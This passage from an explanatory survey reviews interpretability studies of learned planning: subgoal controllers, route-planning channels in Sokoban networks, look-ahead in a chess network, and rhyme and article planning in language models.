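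Kobayashi and colleagues also tested individual codes in the ant world. When they inserted a code for one colour partway through a route, the ant reached that colour 36% of the time, up from 23% without the code. In a second test, the ant had to go from one colour to another that had never directly followed it in training, and the code raised success from 10% to 24%. The codes were noisy because they came from random runs. Still, the ant usually missed its target, so this is weaker evidence of control than the results with labelled controllers.

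Freezing the base network was essential. When the researchers trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the start of a route and never again. This is one of the degenerate solutions that reward-based methods produce, but here it occurred without any reward. The frozen network's activations were already organised around subgoals, whereas joint training could reduce the prediction error without preserving that organisation.

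Finally, the researchers used reward to teach the system the new six-subgoal sequence. The system received a single reward, and only after completing the whole sequence. Choosing one-step actions at random from the trained base network's predictions would succeed about once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reinforce. A system that instead chose among four reliable subgoal controllers would have only $4^6=4{,}096$ possible sequences of six.

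Kobayashi and colleagues call their method internal reinforcement learning. They replaced the part of the metacontroller that sees the future with a policy that sees only the past, and trained this policy to choose codes that led to reward while keeping everything else frozen. The method reached a high success rate in both worlds, while all the alternatives failed to learn within a million episodes. One alternative, whose metacontroller chose a new code at every step, succeeded fairly often at first but couldn't learn from its successes. Longer routines therefore helped the system both find the reward and learn which choices had led to it.

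The final system's abilities came from different places:

| Ability | Source |
|---|---|
| Moving towards a subgoal and avoiding walls | The base network, from predicting experts' actions |
| Tracking which subgoal an expert is pursuing | The base network, from the same training |
| Keeping one subgoal active and switching at the right time | The metacontroller, from the experts' records |
| Following subgoals in a new order | The researchers in the labelled test, and a policy trained by reward in the last one |

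On its own, the base network mostly reproduced the kinds of sequences in its training data and didn't explore new combinations. It had learned the components of new behaviour, but something else had to select and arrange them.

Early in a route, the probes on the base network spread their probability over more than one subgoal, so in one sense this network also held several alternatives. These were possible explanations of what an expert was doing, much as an observer might be unsure whether a friend is walking to the shop or the station. Nothing suggests that the network treated them as actions it could take itself.

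The policy trained by reward chooses between subgoals, but the experiments don't show that it predicts where each would lead before choosing. It may only have learned which code to produce in which situation. If so, the full system can combine extended actions in new ways, but it selects them much as Thorndike's cats selected movements.

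## Plans inside networks that play games

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every target has a box on it. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. A move that looks like progress can make the level unsolvable, and this may not become obvious until twenty moves later. Habits are therefore a poor guide, which is why researchers often use the game to test planning. A network that learns to play it well from reward alone must have acquired either very many good habits or some way of looking ahead.

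### A network with no built-in model of the game

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a Sokoban-playing network called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It is recurrent, so its activations carry over from one move to the next. The usual version has three layers and runs through all of them three times, called ticks, before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, which are grids of numbers with one position for each square of the board. The same small sets of weights operate at every position and mostly connect neighbouring squares.

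Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The reward was 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, with penalties of 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every move. The training rule was model-free, and the network was given no information about what its moves would do. After training, it solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

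DRC networks also solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few moves at the start. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, report a gain of 4.7% when the network receives the opening board ten times. A fixed response to the opening board wouldn't improve with waiting, so the gain suggests planning. But behaviour can mislead, as it did with networks that looked model-based on the two-step task, so Bush and colleagues examined the networks' internals.

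By one definition, a network is planning if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. It doesn't need a separate model of the game, as long as it predicts consequences somehow.

### A map of arrows

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network might plan by marking squares. For each square, they looked for the side from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never". For example, if a box will move two squares right and then one square up onto a target, the correct box labels along its route are right, right, up and never.

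These labels describe the network's own future behaviour, so the researchers could assign them only after watching it play each level to the end. They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the network's activations. The smallest probes used only one layer's 32 activations for one square. Baseline probes used what was visible on that square, such as a wall or a box.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always giving that answer. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which measures how well a probe avoids both misses and false alarms for each label, then averages the five results. A perfect score is 1. Averaging the scores that Bush and colleagues report for each label gives:

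| What the probe predicts | Squares it uses | Baseline | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side from which the player arrives | 1 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Side from which the player arrives | 9 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Direction in which a box leaves | 1 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Direction in which a box leaves | 9 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

A linear probe can't work out a route from the raw board, so the network must have done most of the computation behind the high scores. Adding the eight neighbouring squares raised the baseline's score a lot but the other probes' scores only a little. This suggests that the network uses each square's own position to store what will happen there.

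The researchers also tested whether the network stores a list of moves, such as left, left, up. They trained much larger probes on a whole layer to predict the action one to ten moves ahead, but these did only somewhat better than their baseline. The network's plan is therefore more like a map with arrows that show the order of moves along a route, but not which route the network will follow first.

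### How a route takes shape

Bush and colleagues read the arrows after every tick to see how a plan developed. Some routes grew from a box towards a target, while others grew from a target back towards a box. In one level, a route from the bottom-right box grew until it met another growing backwards from the top-right target. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and it can be much faster than searching from one end. The network also extended several routes within a single tick.

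The arrows sometimes changed in ways that look like evaluation. In one level, they first showed a box being pushed down a corridor along the shortest route to a target. This would have blocked the corridor and cut the player off from another box, and within a few ticks the arrows showed a longer route. In another level, the arrows at first led two boxes to the same target. One box could reach no other target, and by the fifth tick the arrows led the other box elsewhere.

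Bush and colleagues also tried levels unlike any in training. The network still planned routes when there were five or six boxes, and even when there was no player on the board. When they added a wall across a planned route, a new route appeared. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in three of their five examples but not in the other two. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching.

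These are selected examples, mostly from handmade levels, and it's easy to read reasoning into a moving pattern of arrows. The measurements of thinking time are more convincing. Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five moves in each of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the arrows predicted what the network later did with steadily increasing accuracy.

They also built levels that punish haste. A box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target earns a point but seals the corridor. If the plan grows backwards from the far end, a longer corridor should require more time, and it did:

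| Corridor length | Waiting moves needed to solve at least half the levels |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

This is hard to explain if waiting only helps the network's activations settle. In the longest corridors, the arrows at first pointed the player straight into the near box. They then extended back from the far end, and the first move changed when they reached the entrance.

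The benefit of waiting also appeared at the same stage of training as the arrows. The researchers saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million. Copies with clearer arrows gained more from waiting. The correlation doesn't show that one caused the other, since many abilities improve early in training.

### Redrawing the arrows

Bush and colleagues tested whether the arrows guide behaviour by changing them. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could reach its target by a short or a long route. When they left the arrows unchanged, the network took the short route.

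As with the edited disc in Othello-GPT, the researchers pushed the network's activations in the directions the probes had learned. These edits marked squares on the short route "never" and put an arrow on the first square of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with random directions of similar size.

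| Layer changed | Player's path, trained probe | Player's path, random | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, they had drawn an arrow only on the first square of the long route, but the map followed the whole route, so the network had filled in the rest. The random directions worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely from one random set to another. Disturbing the activations on the short route can apparently be enough to divert the player. Consistent with this, the interventions on the player's path worked much less well when the researchers left out the "never" marks.

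In a further experiment, the network had no time to search and solved none of 200 levels with the sealed-corridor trap. When the researchers added an arrow showing the player entering the corridor, or one showing the near box moving out of the way, the network could solve levels it had previously failed. The added arrow replaced several ticks of search, though success depended on the layer and strength of the change. This is perhaps the best evidence that the arrows act as a plan, because random damage to a network rarely makes it better at a puzzle.

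Bush and colleagues found similar arrows in three other Sokoban networks. One had a single layer and nine ticks per move, and another had nine layers and one tick per move. The third was a ResNet, a common type of image network, with 24 blocks and no recurrence. Its box arrows became clearer until about the tenth block and its player arrows until about the sixteenth, so it may have computed where the boxes should go first. The ResNet results are preliminary, but they suggest that a network can carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers.

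### The algorithm in the weights

Taufeeque and colleagues examined a separately trained DRC network and worked out much of how it builds its routes. They didn't need probes to read the plan. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 carry paths, and many of these stand for a single direction. A high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

They tested this by erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous move. The channels could still compute new values from the current board, but the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The network therefore relies on the plan it has stored and doesn't just compute a new one for each move.

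Editing the box channels changed the network's next move to a chosen alternative 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for box probes. Editing the channels that carry the player's path did so 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the corresponding probes. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the differences to probes also picking up channels that correlate with the plan without influencing it.

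#### Extending a route

The weights that connect one channel's grid to another's form small grids called kernels. Some kernels start a route by raising the numbers next to a box or target, and others extend it. If "box right" is active on one square, a forward kernel raises "box right" on the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel raises it on the square to the left, where a box would have to come from. Turning kernels, which pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, are weaker, so a route usually continues straight until something stops it.

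These kernels contain information about what a push does, so they are part of a model of the game. Nobody supplied this model, and the training rule did not specify one.

#### Giving up on a route

Walls produce negative numbers in the path channels. The kernels that extend a route also carry these negative numbers back along it, erasing its last few steps until an alternative can replace them. In one maze, a route growing backwards from the target passed a junction, went round a corner and hit a wall. The negative numbers travelled back towards the junction, and the route then grew in another direction and reached the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network extended the route through the wall.

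They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative number. Making that number positive stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in channels for moves more than about ten steps away, and in 48.9% in channels for nearer moves.

Competing routes also suppress each other. When a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down, both routes appear at first. On the box's own square, the "down" and "right" channels each lower the other's number, so whichever starts slightly higher soon suppresses the other. When the researchers removed these connections, both routes stayed active. Channels for distant moves are not part of this mutual suppression, so the network can store a later push across a square that another box has to cross first.

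#### What the network prefers

Training penalised every move, and the network usually chooses a short route, apparently without comparing lengths directly. Routes grow only a few squares per tick, so a short one usually joins up first and suppresses the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by giving the network two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each had two squares left to fill in, the network chose the longer one. When the long route had three left and the short one had two, it chose the short one.

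So the network evaluates its plans in a limited way. It checks whether a route is possible and favours whichever route connects first and most strongly. It doesn't add up each route's predicted rewards and compare the totals, as a textbook model-based learner would.

#### Why long plans fade

The network learned on small boards, and its routes fade after about 10 to 15 squares on a much larger one. If each added square kept 90% of a route's strength, for example, the strength would fall to 35% after 10 squares and to 1.5% after 40. On one 40×40 maze, the route faded before its two ends could meet, and the network failed.

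Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2, and the network solved the maze without further training. In the example above, this would turn 90% into 108%, so the route would no longer fade. When they multiplied the weights by 1.4, the network got stuck on a wrong route and couldn't backtrack, and activity elsewhere on the board became chaotic. The network had originally failed because these weights were too weak, not because of its method of search. This is more encouraging than the complete failure on longer outputs that Lake and Baroni found, although people who understood the mechanism had to fix it.

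The researchers found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks that they trained from different random starting points. Some of the network's behaviour remains unexplained. It sometimes moves one box part of the way, switches to another and then returns to the first, and nobody knows what determines when it switches. Moving an obstacle slightly can also change its choice of plan for no apparent reason.

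*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) provides a partial check on the earlier findings. Du and Chung gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms internal plans. Without internet access or a record of Bush and colleagues' results, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 main findings. They did well at finding representations of future actions but missed the bidirectional search. The check isn't fully independent, since Chung also worked on the original study and the agents' training data may have included it. The new study adds no mechanism to Taufeeque and colleagues' account.

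### Looking ahead in chess

The first strong evidence of this kind came from chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. They switched off the search and used only the network, a 15-layer transformer that takes one position as input and outputs a probability for every legal move. The network alone reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

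Leela's network learned to match the results of searches that an earlier network had guided, whereas the Sokoban network had only rewards to learn from. If Leela's network looks ahead, it may have learned to approximate those searches, even though it never had to search during training.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require looking ahead. They started with 900,000 and discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn has to capture it, which allows a rook to give checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the checkmate is the third.

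#### Patching one square

Like the Sokoban network, Leela has a separate set of activations for each square. The researchers made a small change to a puzzle that altered the best move but hardly affected the weaker network's output. They ran Leela on both versions and copied the activations for a single square from the altered puzzle into the original. If Leela then gave the right move a lower probability, the original activations for that square must have held information Leela needed to choose it.

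In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also patched every other square except the one where the first move lands and the one they had altered. Patching the most influential of these in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

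They also found how some of this information reaches the first move. A transformer's attention heads move information between positions, and one head in the twelfth layer often carries it from the third move's square to the first move's square. Removing only this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections between squares together.

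Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, such as knights or rooks. When a rook was due to make the third move, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. This should hide what the rook could do from there. It reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

A probe on Leela's network predicted with 92% accuracy the square where the third move would land, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy. The 92% figure applies to puzzles that had one clearly best line and that Leela had already solved, so it doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play.

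#### Deeper lines and alternatives

Jenner and colleagues had tested only one line of play, up to the third move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for later moves. Their accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still better than on a random network, and Cruz judges that move to be near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. Patching the fifth move's square affected the first move in most types of puzzle, but the size of the effect varied widely.

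Cruz also studied alternative lines of play in 609 puzzles. Disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made Leela choose the other. This suggests that the network represents more than one continuation, as someone comparing options would. It doesn't show that Leela evaluates the lines and compares them, because the second line could be the next most familiar pattern.

This alternative is harder to dismiss in chess than in Sokoban. A strong player can recognise a standard sacrifice at a glance, including where the final move will land. In 83% of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. Their results were weaker in the other puzzles. Cruz found that the head in the twelfth layer mattered most when the reply was a capture of this kind, and that no single head mattered much when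 the first two moves landed on different squares.

Probes find information about the opponent's reply, but patching its square has surprisingly little direct effect when that square differs from those of the player's moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may usually be obvious in these puzzles. Nobody has described the steps by which Leela gets from the first move to the third, so the evidence for look-ahead is clearer than the evidence for search.

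The network's ability to look ahead doesn't always determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors, which are preferences for certain moves acquired in training, can override look-ahead in this network. The network can therefore represent a good line of play and still choose a more familiar move. These preferences also affect the full engine by guiding which moves its explicit search explores.

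### Whether these are only heuristics

Changing the arrows in the Sokoban network sends the player down the long path, so the arrows aren't only a by-product of decisions made elsewhere. The network also solves new levels and draws a new route around a wall that appears halfway through a game, which a memorised table of levels couldn't explain. These results rule out some versions of the objection that such a network has learned a large collection of rules of thumb, and that people see plans in it because they went looking for them.

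But the sceptic is right about Sokoban in another sense, because Taufeeque and colleagues' account contains only simple local rules, such as "if a box goes right from here, make it more likely to go right from the next square". Each kernel is a set of learned associations. Together the kernels build a route, test whether it's possible and replace it if it isn't. The network thus uses associations to produce plans of many steps, much as links produce a goal-directed lever press in De Wit and Dickinson's model.

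The network's plans are sequences of future actions that it crudely checks against some of their consequences and then follows, so it makes little sense to ask whether it uses heuristics or plans. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term from AI safety for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The label seems fair if the goal is just to connect boxes to targets, but the network has little freedom in what it pursues.

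Sokoban also makes planning unusually easy to learn. The whole board is visible, every move has a predictable result, and nothing moves unless the player does. The network's grid matches the game's, so what a kernel learns about a push on one square applies to every other square. A language model that picks a rhyme before writing the line has no such grid to plan on. Bush and colleagues also found preliminary signs of similar representations in a simple version of Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player, but that game also has a visible grid. They leave open whether a general-purpose network could learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

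Chess adds an opponent, but its rules are still fixed and both players can see the whole board. Neither game tests whether a network can plan to find something out, such as whether the shop is open, before deciding what to do next.

These experiments also didn't change the networks' goals. Bush and colleagues moved walls and redrew routes, but a box on a target was always worth the same. The equivalent of spoiling a rat's sugar would be to make one target worthless and see whether the network immediately stops planning to put boxes there. Their network can't be tested this way in its current form, because its input doesn't include what each target is worth.

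## Plans inside language models

A language model writes one token at a time, and the first stage of its training scores only its prediction of the next token. But writing a rhyming couplet or a working program seems to need some preparation, because a bad early word choice can rule out the right word later.

### Why next-token training could go either way

Take the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word is "a" or "an", depending on a noun that comes after it. Suppose such sentences continue with "an accountant" 70% of the time, "a bookkeeper" 20% and "an auditor" 10%. The best prediction for "an" is then 80%. In general, the right probability for a next token $x$ is the total probability of all the continuations $s$ that begin with it:

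$$P(x\mid\text{text so far})=\sum_{s\text{ begins with }x}P(s\mid\text{text so far})$$

A perfect next-token predictor has to take account of what comes later. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) makes this argument, citing a theoretical result by Blondel and colleagues that next-token prediction is equivalent to modelling whole sequences. Training can also directly reward preparing for later words, because later positions in a transformer use the activations at earlier ones. An activation that doesn't help predict the next word can still reduce the error on a word ten places later.

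But real models aren't perfect predictors, and a model can do fairly well by learning that "a" is more common than "an". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, suggest that planning is hard to learn, so models may acquire it only after they have exhausted simpler ways to reduce their error. They also point to teacher forcing, the training method in which a model predicts each word of an existing text from the words before it. If the model wrongly expects "a", the penalty is small, and the text still supplies "an" before the model has to predict "accountant". It never has to finish a sentence that it has started badly. A model trained by reward on its own writing does have to continue from its own mistakes, so this kind of training may create more pressure to plan.

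Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found that models trained to predict several tokens at once were only modestly less short-sighted than models trained to predict one at a time. How far ahead the models' activations carried information depended more on the task than on the kind of training.

### Forward and backward planning

Researchers have often looked for plans by training probes to predict future words from a model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen give an example of why this isn't enough to show planning. A model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is so predictable that a probe could probably predict many future numbers from its activations, but the task requires no planning.

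Hanna and Ameisen therefore require a model to have an internal representation of a future word or concept that does two things:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later, at least one token beyond the next.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that make the planned one fit.

A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. This would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if "Austin" also caused the model to write "is". That is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

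This definition is stricter than decodability because it is causal. It is looser than the usual idea of a plan because it doesn't require the model to represent a sequence of steps or judge where they lead. A word that meets both conditions is more like an endpoint that influences the words leading up to it.

### A rhyme chosen at the line break

The best-known evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise by writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme at the end.

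To find out, they trained a second network to approximate the model's activations using 30 million features, each of which tends to respond to a single recognisable concept. They then traced which features had contributed to the word "rabbit". Important features were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for words with a similar ending, including "rabbit" and "habit".

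These features also affected the words in between. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit", with no comparison. So the evidence meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. Steering the model away from "rabbit" and "habit" and towards "green" changed the ending only when the researchers did it at the line break.

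Lindsey and colleagues then inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model normally continued with a line ending in "night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", a line that makes sense and leads up to the inserted word even though that word breaks the rhyme.

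The "rabbit" and "habit" features come close to being options, because the model represents both words before writing either, and each leads to a different line. But the experiment doesn't show that the model predicts how good each line would be and compares the two. It may just use whichever word's feature is more active.

It's also unclear how often language models plan ahead. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may have written the others without planning, or the researchers may have failed to find the features for the plan. They report that their tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes.

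*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a similar effect, found with a method that associates each word in the vocabulary with a direction in the model's activations. Given "The soldier marched into the night", the model represented "fight" at the start of the next line and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped only the "fight" and "light" components of the activations, the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" is backward planning, though over just one word. Because the researchers made the swap at every position, this example doesn't show when the model selected its rhyme.

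### One word ahead: "a" or "an"

Claude's weights aren't public, so Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in Qwen-3, a family of open models. They studied the internals of five, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. In their simplest task, a model had to continue sentences like the one about financial records.

All five models usually got "a" right, but "a" was also the more common answer, and the two smallest models always chose it. Among the other three, accuracy on "an" rose with size, and only the largest got more than 80% of these cases right. The smaller models sometimes made mistakes even when they had correctly predicted what was coming. In a similar task about how many dogs were left, some worked out the number correctly but wrote "there are 1 dog".

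Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned noun that were active before the article. They tested them in two ways:

1. In sentences the model had completed correctly, they set these features to zero. Performance on "an" fell, while performance on "a" hardly changed.
2. In sentences the model had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five. The models became much more likely to choose "an", including the ones with 4 and 8 billion weights. Multiplying random features didn't help.

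The planned noun therefore seems to matter most when the model has to write "an" instead of its usual "a". The middle-sized models have the beginnings of the same mechanism, but far fewer planning features are active when they fail to write "an" than when they succeed.

One objection is that the model has simply learned to associate "accountant" with "an", so anything that activates the noun also makes the article more likely. Hanna and Ameisen tested the most direct version of this by boosting the noun features while freezing all the others. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through other features, such as those for saying "a" or "an". Each step in that chain is still a learned link, but the chain runs from a word the model hasn't written yet to the word it writes now, which a simple preference for frequent words can't explain.

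The model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word. That explanation is less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the model plans in a similar way and the number determines the verb.

### Couplets in open models

A couplet requires a model to look further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 opening lines on 43 topics and asked five Qwen-3 models to complete the couplets. The largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or 80% if a shared vowel counted as a rhyme.

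Unlike Claude, the model usually began the second line with little sign of planning. Features that activate as the end of a line approaches then made it retrieve from the first line the sound it had to match. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the original sound at the end of the first line and boosted another, the two largest models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

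To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the line written under this intervention (the steered line) and from the model's normal line. They then had the model finish both lines while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the steered line to lead to that rhyme, the rhyme should have been more likely after the steered line than after the normal one. It was about equally likely after both, so they concluded that the models do little backward planning in couplets.

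In a few couplets, however, the 14-billion-weight model had a feature for a particular word, such as "night", before it began a short phrase like "in the night". Adding such features to ordinary stories sometimes made the model write the whole phrase. This looks like planning a few words ahead.

#### A different result from a different test

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a much more positive conclusion. They reported implicit planning in all 23 models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion weights and included some from the Qwen-3 family.

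Researchers calculated the average difference between a model's activations for opening lines with two different rhyme sounds, then added this difference to the activations at a single token near the end of a new opening line. Most models switched to the new rhyme about as reliably as they normally rhymed. The words before the rhyme changed too. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma-2-9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that sound like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

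One test for backward planning was to remove a couplet's first line and final rhyme word, then have the model complete what was left. If "Soaring above bathed in a golden" leads to "light" even when there's nothing to rhyme with, the line must have been written to suit that ending. Every model tested produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance. When a line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme sound, the models produced that sound about as often as they produced the original sound for normal lines.

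The two findings about Qwen-3 can both be true because the tests measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it finished the line, which could have hidden a small contribution from the line itself. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so any help had to come from the second line. Their test can detect preparation that starts only a word or two before the rhyme, which is compatible with the short phrases Hanna and Ameisen found.

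Maar and colleagues' test also has a weakness. Words that rhyme with "light" include "night" and "bright", so steering a model towards the sound may also steer it towards the subject of light. A line about moonlight will often end in "light" without any plan. This probably doesn't fully explain their results, because they used ten rhyme sounds and some, such as "-ick", have no obvious theme.

The studies also define planning differently. Maar and colleagues count as planning a representation of any property of the future word, such as its rhyme sound, and any earlier wording that makes the planned ending more likely. Hanna and Ameisen look for a representation of a specific word or concept that causes the model to write a context that suits it. A model that has only a vague tendency towards a rhyme could meet the first definition but not the second.

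The results for "a" and "an" are easier to reconcile. Maar and colleagues shifted the choice of article in all 23 models by steering them towards a different noun, so the noun can influence the article even in small models. Without intervention, Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models always wrote "a", so any influence the noun had was too weak to make them write "an".

#### Where the rhyme is when the model uses it

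In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined where in the text a model keeps information about its upcoming rhyme. Their probes could predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models in all three families they tested. In ordinary prose, their probes could predict a word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

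They then tested whether the models used this information. They ran a model on a line ending in one word, such as "fear", and copied its activations into a run on the same line ending in another, such as "fright". The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the copied word, when they replaced the activations in all layers at one position:

| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
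|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had. The other models kept relying on the last word of the first line, even when a probe could also find the rhyme at the line break. This is another case in which a probe finds information at a position where the model doesn't appear to use it.

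The high numbers in the first column aren't evidence of planning. Replacing the activations for "fright" with those for "fear" in every layer is much like changing the word in the prompt, and any model that can rhyme will then rhyme with "fear". Some of Maar and colleagues' evidence has the same problem, because steering at the last word worked in all their models, typically in the lower layers. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. The two studies agree on this point.

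In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Changing only what these heads carried redirected the rhyme 57% of the time, while replacing all the activations at the line break in the best single layer redirected it 63% of the time. These rates are rough because the experiment used only five pairs of lines, with 20 completions each, but the difference between this model and the others is very large.

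Ma and Rui scored only the final rhyme, so their results concern forward planning. A model that has no useful information at the line break could still start preparing for its rhyme halfway through the second line. Maar and colleagues found something like this even in Gemma-2-9B, where two attention heads carry much of the rhyme's influence on later words. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect word choice only near its end.

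The disagreement is therefore mostly about methods and definitions. It is still uncertain how early in a line the rhyme starts to affect the other words, especially in the Qwen-3 models. Removing the last two, three or four words in Maar and colleagues' test, instead of only the last one, would help answer this.

### Planning and improvising in the same model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, tried to distinguish planning from improvising without deciding in advance how far ahead to look. They count a feature as planning if it promotes a future word and if suppressing it early changes the next word and at least one word after that, and removes the future word from the output. If a feature influences the future word only immediately before the model writes it, they count the model as improvising.

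Given the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes about as well as Claude's line. But none of the model's features met the criteria for planning. Features for the sound of "grab it" and for compulsion (from "had to grab") combined to produce "habit" only at the last word. So a rhyme alone doesn't show whether a model planned it.

The same model did appear to plan when writing code. In one task it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. When the model was predicting the comma after the list's name, it already had active features promoting the "1" it would need several tokens later. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

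Nainani and colleagues examined 60 programming tasks that the model could solve. They classified the model as planning in 13 and improvising in 11, and couldn't clearly classify the other 36. In some of the unclear cases, the future word already appeared in the prompt, or suppressing the feature produced nonsense.

Some reported cases of planning in language models are doubtful. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, a plan for the "2" in the formula was traced back to a feature on the word "find" near the start of the prompt. The model processes text from left to right, so it hadn't reached the words that specify what to find. That feature can't represent a plan for this formula, although features later in the text might.

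Nainani and colleagues also tested the base version of the model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvising tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It often still planned, but for the wrong output. In the tetrahedral task, it had features promoting both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula. This suggests that instruction training improved the model's choice between plans it could already form, though the evidence comes from a few examples in one small model.

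### Plans longer than a line

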